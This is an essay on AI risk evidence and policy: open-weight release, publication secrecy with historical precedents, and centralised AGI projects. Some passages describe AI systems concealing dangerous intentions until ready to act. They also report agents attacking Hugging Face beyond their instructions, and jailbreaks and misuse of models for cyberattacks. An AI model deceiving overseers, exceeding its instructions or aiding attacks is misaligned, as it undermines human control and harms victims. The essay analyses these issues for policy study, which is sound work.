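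One reader of the essay objected that a lack of evidence that AGI is close is still weak evidence that it isn't, which fits the calculation above. Another said that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and suggested training people to respond to a chosen AI advance in the same way. A capability threshold that a government publishes in advance could have this effect, since officials would already have agreed what to do when a model reached it.

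### A system that hides the signs

Some people who fear AI takeover make the stronger claim that a dangerous system would deliberately behave well until it was ready to act. Suppose such a system has only a 1% chance of giving a visible sign in a year, while the false-alarm rate is still 5%. A year without signs then raises the chance of danger from 30% to about 31%.

Good and bad behaviour cannot both be evidence for the same danger, so anyone who relies on this argument must count a visible danger sign as evidence against danger. In the same example, the sign would lower the chance of danger to about 8%, because it would more probably be a false alarm than a mistake by such a careful system.

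A more careful version of the claim separates today's systems from later ones. If a clumsy system does something its developers didn't want, that is evidence that they can't yet control what they train. A more skilful system might have similar faults and hide them better, so its good behaviour would be less reassuring. Researchers can test this version's predictions by looking for early, badly hidden deception in current models and by examining a model's activations, which may be harder for it to disguise than its answers.

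### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander accepts that a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions, but doesn't think this justifies restricting open weights now. In his August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly, sometimes too strongly, after a small one. He thinks campaigning for early restrictions uses up a lot of goodwill, so he would campaign for them only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

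Superintelligence meets that condition. Alexander expects an AI planning to take over to avoid alarming anyone until it could win, and he thinks preparing for it might take years of research. Criminals with open-weight models don't meet the condition. If they use the models for hacking, they may do billions of dollars of damage, after which he expects governments to panic and ban open weights. He also concedes that defenders with their own open models might prevent this, and thinks the benefits of openness are large enough to give them a chance.

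He applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism, which worries him more. Most attackers have been incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would have to make such attacks twice as effective before it made them 1,000 times as effective. He expects an early AI-assisted attack to kill a few people and lead to a ban before anyone could kill thousands.

One strength of the argument is that a ban after a small disaster would come while the models in circulation were still only slightly dangerous. Nobody could recall those copies, but the ban might prevent the release of much more dangerous models. This works only if the ban also stops new releases from other countries.

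Alexander himself raises what he considers the strongest counterargument. Biological terrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI's help is still modest. The likelihood of this depends on how long that period lasts. Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if AI's help doubles every four months. If there is one attempt a year on average, the chance of no attempts in three years is 5%. If there is one every five years, the chance is 55%.

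He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough. The calculation shows that frequency matters a great deal, but an early attempt also has to be noticeable. Doubling the usual number of deaths changes nothing if that number is zero, and investigators may never learn that a failed attacker used AI.

### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

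Researchers can learn something about the danger before an attack happens by testing what knowledge models contain and what people can do with them, although the results don't always agree.

Models now often beat experts on written questions about biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 models on laboratory methods and troubleshooting for human pathogens. Their scores ranged from 48.3% to 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* tested whether AI agents could carry out steps in addition to answering questions. The best models matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented procedures, but their results were mixed when a task required creativity, and they couldn't automate the whole process.

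In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

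The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. METR (2026) points out that one of the models, OpenAI's o3, had earlier outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Its strong performance on expert questions therefore didn't give beginners much practical help.

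Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and participants with AI generally got further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage.

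The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and the beginners couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells helps more than reading about it.

### What the null result is worth

So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds, and that otherwise it had no effect. With a 5% false-positive rate, the null result lowers that 30% to about 22%, or to about 11% if the possible effect was a tripling.

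Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, measured how much the result changed people's minds. They surveyed 77 forecasters, including virology and biosecurity specialists, before the results came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

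This supports the sceptics' claim that experts tend to overestimate the danger. But the results had only a modest effect on forecasts of an actual disaster. The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

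Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought such trials were informative, but didn't believe that beginners' inability to succeed in a laboratory was the main thing preventing an outbreak.

The trial also tested only beginners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The review also cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but all its tasks were done on a computer. The laboratory trial excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even its successful participants didn't show that they could make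 a virus on their own. The AI models used in the trial are now more than a year old.

Together, the biology results are some evidence that AI models did not greatly help beginners in 2025. The effects on trained biologists, and the effects of current models, are much less certain.

### Signs from cyber tests

Cyber tests are closer to the real danger, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. In April 2026 AISI saw a jump in cyber ability with Mythos Preview. The same model also built working attacks from software patches. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber danger, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

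These findings count as danger signs even if nobody has used the models to cause a disaster. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a test has learned more than it would from another year without a disaster. The evidence is still limited, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and OpenAI rated its own product.

Some developers now act on test results before anyone has observed harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The company called this a precaution, prompted by the model's improving results in its evaluations. Under this approach the developer has to rule out the danger, whereas the NTIA had waited for evidence that restrictions were needed.

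A test can also show that safeguards are weak without showing that the resulting answers would work. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard took a week to get Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks. This is good evidence that the model would help someone with bad intentions, but testers would still have to check whether its help was any better than what that person could find elsewhere.

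### Misuse of closed and open models

By late 2026 the evidence also included many real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users behind it included suspected state spies, criminals who stole data for ransom, and a politically motivated individual. Anthropic found that each kind of user could run campaigns against many victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier.

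All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's less powerful models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and credits this partly to their safeguards. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is.

The biology cases are harder to interpret. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases of researchers using Claude for advanced work that could have both peaceful and harmful applications. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, is more definite than Anthropic's account supports. The company called the people working scientists and said, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Legitimate biology can look a lot like preparation for a weapon, so the false-alarm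 rate is high and a single case is weaker evidence.

Some of the attacks that investigators reported in the autumn used open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, all using open models from Z.ai or DeepSeek. Neither company's models refused to help. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 organisations. The investigators, from Palo Alto Networks, thought that one person or a small team had run all the operations.

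The attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI gave them a real but limited uplift. An attacker who once had time for one or two targets could now work on 19, but the attacks were no more complex, so the investigators still recommended ordinary defences such as patching.

In November the FBI warned about a different tool, which lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the tool's users most often chose Chinese models, especially a cheap group of models from DeepSeek. On 2 December, Cimpanu's *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen passwords and similar secrets from more than 400 organisations. The number of victims shows how widely an AI-assisted attack can spread, but doesn't by itself show whether the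 attack depended on open weights.

Even people who write favourably about open models began to reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws that became public that month. He is encouraged that more people were working to repair the flaws, and thinks the strain on security teams may show that the system is working. A rise in reported flaws can mean that attackers have more opportunities, that defenders are finding problems sooner, or both.

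These attacks are an early test of Alexander's prediction that hacking would lead to a panic and a ban. So far it hasn't, and the White House repeated its support for open weights 11 days after the FBI's warning. Alexander may still be right if a more expensive attack comes, but governments seem willing to tolerate a lot of hacking before they restrict models. If they are, his plan depends more on a small biological attack happening in time.

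### An attack that nobody requested

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a different kind of sign, because no person chose the target. It is direct evidence that developers can't reliably keep powerful agents within their instructions, a problem many people had until then considered hypothetical.

It is less relevant to whether to release weights, because the agents ran inside OpenAI and a ban on open-weight models wouldn't have stopped them. But it does suggest that a release could be more harmful, since people who download a similar model could run it with even fewer controls.

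Washington's response to the attack was mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, subtitled "Hearing The Fire Alarm", reports that Altman met members of Congress soon afterwards. When reporters asked whether the attack had come up, he said "not really". But members of both parties introduced a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. Mowshowitz notes that the bill wouldn't cover open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

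The incident partly fits Yudkowsky's account. People who already feared loss of control saw it as an alarm, while others treated it as a security failure that OpenAI could correct. But it counts against the strongest claim about hidden danger, because these agents showed a serious problem before they could do much worse.

### Why closed models produced most of the early signs

Until the autumn of 2026, most of the clear danger signs came from closed models. These signs included the strongest cyber results, the attack on Hugging Face and the misuse that Anthropic reported. Supporters of openness see this as evidence that closing a model doesn't make it safe. Restrictions on open weights would have prevented none of these events, and an open model helped Hugging Face investigate the attack.

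Supporters of restrictions give two other explanations. The first is that the most capable models are closed, so dangerous abilities appear in them first, giving early warning about open models, which reach a similar level some months later. The second is that developers of closed models can see how people use them. CBS News observes that Anthropic discovered the suspicious biology work partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. If someone had done the same work with an open model on their own computer, its developer would not have seen it.

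The second explanation changes how much we should infer from a lack of reports. If the company running a closed service would detect 90% of serious misuse within a year and the developer of an open model only 5%, a year without reports should reassure us a lot about the closed service and hardly at all about the open model. The actual detection rates are unknown, and a company may also overlook misuse on its own service or choose not to report it.

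The autumn attacks show that misuse of open models can still be detected. The FBI examined systems that attackers controlled, and victims of hacking often notice that someone has taken their data. A lack of hacking reports would therefore be some evidence that people were not using even open models for hacking, but by November there were plenty of reports. In biology, someone could use an open model for months without harming anyone or leaving a record that others could see, and the first sign of misuse might be the attack itself.

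## Withholding research findings

A laboratory can withhold a model's weights by guarding a very large file, but to withhold a finding it has to guard what its staff know. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure. An engineer can explain a better training method in conversation, or take it to a new employer without copying any files.

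A secret becomes much harder to keep as more people know it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of passing it on each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000.

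A laboratory that keeps a method secret gains time only until somebody else has the same idea, and it can't tell how long that will be.

A finding is also harder to judge than a finished model, which testers can check for dangerous abilities. A finding may matter only when someone combines it with others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed known improvements from a small language model to see how much computing each one saved. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older kind of network, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A review board that judged the paper behind each improvement on its own might have approved them all.

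AI researchers also publish by default. Shevlane describes a conference system in which reviewers judge papers on scientific merit. Authors can ask for a citation, but they can't stop anyone from using their published ideas. He found that this system gave new rules about risk only weak support.

### Do leaked algorithms still matter?

Scott Alexander now thinks he overestimated the danger of leaked ideas. In a footnote to his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he explains that critics of OpenAI's original plan didn't yet know about compute, training or scaling. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could act as a frontier laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening because people who download a model can use and fine-tune it, but few have the computing power to train a better successor.

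Whether he is right depends partly on how much progress comes from better algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic improvement by how much the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. If it falls by a factor of *a* while developers increase their compute by a factor of *b*, algorithms account for log *a*/(log *a* + log *b*) of progress on a logarithmic scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

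The estimates of *a* come from different methods:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a figure from the falling cost of running open models.
- Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, gives a best guess after comparing several informal estimates.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's own guess, which includes improvements made after the main training.
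- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Algorithms' share if compute grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3-fold | 41% |
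| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 30% to 53% |
| Eli | 6.3-fold | 53% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (likely range 2 to 50) | 59% (30% to 71%) |
| MIRI | About 60-fold | 72% |

These figures are rough, and much of the progress attributed to better algorithms may come from better training data. MIRI's estimate also concerns how cheaply developers can match an existing ability, so it is weak evidence of how fast better algorithms advance the frontier.

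Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. That compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers contributed only a factor of 7.5. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

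Alexander's remark therefore holds up fairly well for the frontier, where a leaked method is of limited use without a great many chips, but less well for a fixed dangerous ability. If last year's best model could already help someone make a weapon, better methods will let more and more groups build a model with that ability, even if none of them ever reaches the frontier.

The largest improvements may also help rich laboratories most. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, and found that its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically, to two changes that work better at larger scale. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an earlier version of their results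 implied that gains independent of scale were only about 2.6-fold over 11 years. But Gundlach and colleagues experimented on tiny models and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude to reach these totals.

Researchers can often discover better AI algorithms with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took less than a millionth of the compute used in today's largest training runs. Barnett could count only published experiments, so the compute actually used was higher. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances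 needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small group may therefore find a promising idea but be unable to show that it works at the frontier.

Secrecy delays groups with small budgets longest. Suppose a laboratory hides a method that cuts the compute needed to a third. A rival whose compute grows fivefold a year can make up the difference in about eight months without discovering the method. Making up for the transformer, which by one estimate gave a 7.2-fold saving, would take the rival about 15 months. A university whose budget doesn't grow has to wait until someone else discovers and publishes the method.

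### Physicists and nuclear fission

Scientists tried to keep dangerous findings secret long before AI. Early in 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that this would lead to a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. By his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible.

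In March 1939, experiments in New York and Paris suggested that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, reports that Enrico Fermi wanted to publish the results, while Szilard and Edward Teller didn't. The physicists tried to restrict publication themselves, without government backing. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, records that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, apparently because an American journal had already printed a letter on the subject, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

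One refusal was enough to defeat the plan to withhold findings, as in the unilateralist's curse. In April 1939, after the French results appeared, two chemists in Hamburg told the German War Office that uranium might make a powerful explosive. Physicists kept publishing on fission for about another year, and a review in January 1940 cited nearly 100 papers on the subject.

The next attempt, a committee that Gregory Breit proposed in April 1940 to control publication in American scientific journals, worked better. Europe was now at war, and editors could send potentially sensitive papers to the committee instead of relying on each author to withhold them. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to hold back a short letter. Turner thought it was too speculative to do any harm, but Szilard saw that it pointed to another route to a bomb. Turner withheld the letter until 1946.

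Secrecy became fairly complete later in 1940, and the government took it over during the war. It probably had some effect. Physicists in New York had withheld a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German researchers made a faulty measurement and turned to a much scarcer material. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project.

Other physicists lost access to the work. TIME reported during the war that the Physical Review had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was unclassified. Withholding papers could also reveal that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

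Ord (2022) warns against using the history of the atomic bomb as a guide to other technologies. In 1940 the physicists were few, had a common enemy, and could rely on a small number of journals to withhold papers. AI researchers are far more numerous, work for competing companies and countries, and can put a paper online without an editor's approval.

### Cryptography and the rule of 1985

In the 1970s American academics began to publish research on strong encryption, which the National Security Agency had largely had to itself. The agency worried that foreign governments would use the published methods to protect their messages. In 1977 one of its employees, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional society that some conference papers might break arms export rules. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a computer scientist's patent application, then withdrew it after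 protests.

The NSA's director asked for a dialogue, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold something but couldn't compel them. One member, George Davida, whose patent application had been placed under a secrecy order, dissented.

Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA for review, but this didn't stop public cryptography from growing. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. A copy had already gone to outside readers, and one of them passed it to an activist who posted it online.

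Voluntary review placed little burden on researchers because they could ignore it, but the legal controls did more harm. According to Scher and colleagues, the government used arms export rules until 1996 to limit private development and use of cryptography, and has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents over the decades. Companies shipped deliberately weakened encryption abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use it.

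The wider dispute over scientific secrecy led to a clearer rule for universities. In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covers federally funded fundamental research. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should classify such research if national security requires control, and otherwise leave it unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise.

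NSDD-189 gives researchers a clear rule and prevents officials from inventing a vague category of sensitive but unclassified science. But it provides no option between secrecy and full publication, which is a problem for a finding that a few thousand specialists need and others might misuse. It also excludes proprietary research, so it covers a university team with a federal grant but not a company that develops a better training method with its own money, which can publish the method or keep it secret.

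### The bird flu papers

The lack of a middle category caused trouble in 2011, when two groups submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus to Science and Nature. The groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic, and the US government had helped fund the work.

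In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, but the authors and journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work.

The compromise soon ran into practical problems. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need the missing details, but nobody had a system for deciding who should receive them. Export laws also made it hard to share unpublished details with foreigners. Participants in a February meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay.

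In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full in May and June 2012, so the restriction lasted only about half a year. The research pause lasted about a year instead of 60 days, which delayed legitimate work on flu as well as the experiments that worried people.

The board had intervened too late. The experiments were complete, reviewers had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. A new US policy of March 2012 told funding agencies to look for such risks in the projects they support, so that they could act before there were dangerous results to withhold. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had also acted early, agreeing on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments, so there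 were no results from those experiments to suppress.

### What AI laboratories keep to themselves

In November 2018 MIRI announced one of the strictest publication policies in AI, under which it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It was looking for ways to make advanced AI easier to understand and control, and feared that its insights might also help others build more powerful systems. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without asking at every step whether an idea was safe to share.

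In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its new research results private by default. This made it hard for outsiders to correct mistakes and for donors to judge whether MIRI deserved their money. Two years later, MIRI reported that the research had gone more slowly than it had hoped. The policy may have kept dangerous ideas private, but outsiders can't tell whether the research produced any.

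OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

Other laboratories were becoming more cautious too. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reported in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023) that Anthropic rarely published work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

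In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers. According to current and former staff, the company imposed a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic and required more people to approve them. It had also reportedly blocked a paper that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with a rival's.

OpenAI became more open in one respect in November 2026, when Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the company's perplexity scores, but such scores don't reveal how a developer trained its models. Meta and DeepSeek have shared much more. Barnett could trace so many improvements because both companies had described the training of their open models in detail, and five of the 17 he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. When one laboratory stops publishing, others can still learn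 from those that continue. Scher estimates that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would be limited to open research, perhaps several months behind.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A laboratory that withholds a model's weights can often say whom it wants to stop, such as criminals or terrorists. But the people best able to use findings about how to train a better model are usually its competitors, so it is hard to tell whether a laboratory withholds findings for safety or for profit. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument about racing thinks a careful leader should lengthen its lead, and a company that cares only about profit wants to do the same.

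Safety and commercial reasons for secrecy lead to different choices in other cases. A company concerned about safety would share evidence of a fault in its own model, since its rivals' models may have the same fault, whereas a company protecting its sales would rather hide it. If the Financial Times report is accurate, DeepMind's decision about the unfavourable Gemini paper looks commercial. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's size and training method is more ambiguous, because these details would help a rival build a similar model but would be of little use to someone writing spam. MIRI had no product to protect, so its policy is the clearest example of secrecy for safety.

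A company could make its safety reasons more believable by showing the withheld findings to independent reviewers bound by confidentiality, who could confirm that the danger was real without helping a competitor. Wasil and colleagues propose that each laboratory set up a review board for catastrophic risks, with members from its safety and security teams, and complete a questionnaire about those risks before it publishes. That would be better than relying on a manager's instinct, but the board's members would still work for the company.

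### A treaty that would limit research

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI went much further in their draft agreement of November 2025. They want the US and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The researchers call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but believe the training limits would fail without it.

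Their figures show why. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a run of 10²² operations could match one of today's 10²⁴ runs after about 4.2 years, and anyone with those 16 chips could complete it in a week. A single breakthrough like the transformer, or a new approach that needs little compute, could make this happen sooner.

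The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- ways to train models across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to evade the limits on training
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

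Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Countries would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited kind. The division could move the boundaries as the technology changed.

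Under the draft, whether a finding is restricted therefore depends on what it would do, and officials decide the hard cases. The draft sets no numerical thresholds for "significantly" and "dramatically", and researchers often don't know what an idea will do until they have tested it at scale. A chemist who speeds up the training of a drug-discovery model might find a method that works just as well for language models. Since about half of Barnett's improvements needed only modest hardware, the rules would also affect many people outside the large companies.

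One of the draft's precedents is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Under NSDD-189, by contrast, research stays open until officials classify it. The draft is closer to the Atomic Energy Act. It asks countries to set up a secure way to report restricted discoveries that people make by accident, much as the US does for classified information.

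Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with controls on publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher guesses that an agreement with criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The fission case somewhat supports the idea that secrecy works better when institutions back it. The draft agreement would need far more institutional backing than the physicists did, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

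### Findings that serve both safety and capability

Some of the most useful safety research has also made AI more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train systems on human judgements of their behaviour, because they wanted AI to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. The method later helped turn language models into popular chat assistants, which brought in money for further development.

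A safety motive isn't enough to decide whether to publish a finding. Under the MIRI researchers' draft, a method that made models both safer and much more capable could be restricted, because the rule depends on the method's effects. A laboratory can use Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to ask who would gain most from the finding and how soon they would discover it anyway.

A safety method also does little good if only its inventor uses it. Take the earlier example of ten independent projects, which had a 40% chance of producing at least one badly aligned system. Suppose one project finds a method that halves its own 5% risk:

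| What the inventor does | Projects | Risk for each | Chance of at least one bad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the method secret | 10 | 2.5% for the inventor, 5% for the others | 39% |
| Publishes it, and everyone uses it | 10 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Publishes it, and it attracts ten more projects | 20 | 2.5% | 40% |

Publication is much better here unless the method also makes AI so much easier to build that the number of projects doubles. The inventor could avoid that risk by sharing the method privately with the nine existing projects, if it trusted them and antitrust law allowed it. The calculation assumes that everyone would use the method, but a careless developer might not if it slowed the work down.

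A laboratory can sometimes publish part of a finding and restrict the rest. It might announce that models recognise safety tests, so that others stop relying on those tests, but share the code only with people who need it. The bird flu case shows that the laboratory should choose those people and set up a way to reach them before it has something urgent to send. Wasil and colleagues also suggest storing findings in private repositories that record the date. Researchers could later prove that they had the idea first, which would give them less reason to rush a doubtful result into print.

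## Whether concentrated control is the greater danger

A laboratory that withholds a model or a finding can still use it. Restrictions therefore favour whoever already has the technology, and the advantage grows as AI becomes more powerful. Critics of centralisation fear that the organisation in charge might misuse its power, make a mistake that nobody else can correct, or become impossible to remove.

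### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how merging the West's AGI projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. By "Western" they mostly mean American.

A merger would leave no domestic competitors to race against. But teams inside the project might still compete, and a government could instead reduce racing by regulating separate companies. Competition can also make companies more careful, because it gives them a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much.

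Merging American AI projects might not slow the race with China at all. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead, but China could respond by merging its own projects. Suppose the US would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger cut the American time by a quarter, to 18 months, and China did nothing, the US lead would double from six months to 12. If China also cut its time by a quarter, to 22.5 months, the lead would shrink to 4.5 months.

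The American project might also gain less speed than expected, because large organisations tend to be bureaucratic and fewer projects try fewer ideas. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even a longer lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down, which could be politically difficult for a project set up to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising could either ease or intensify the race, but their best guess is that it would intensify it.

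### Easier to guard, more attractive to steal from

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them, and probably the government's best protection. If there are several projects, a thief needs to break into only the weakest.

But a single project would be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and perhaps sooner. Suppose they make six serious attempts a year, two on each of three companies, and each has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 26%. If a merged project reduced the chance per attempt to 2%, the yearly chance would fall to about 11% with six attempts, but 15 attempts would bring it back to 26%. The thieves might also get a more capable model than any of the three companies would have built.

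Size creates other weaknesses, since every extra employee or building gives attackers another way in. A government could also protect several companies, or require them to meet a high standard and rely on the profit motive. Hadshar and Davidson can't say whether a merger would make theft less likely overall. They think it would do more to stop weaker groups than to stop China, which has the resources for a difficult attack and would have a stronger motive.

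### Where the power would go

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any separate company and no rivals with the skill and incentive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A president can also work much more closely with one project than with five, and the more closely they work, the less either can check the other.

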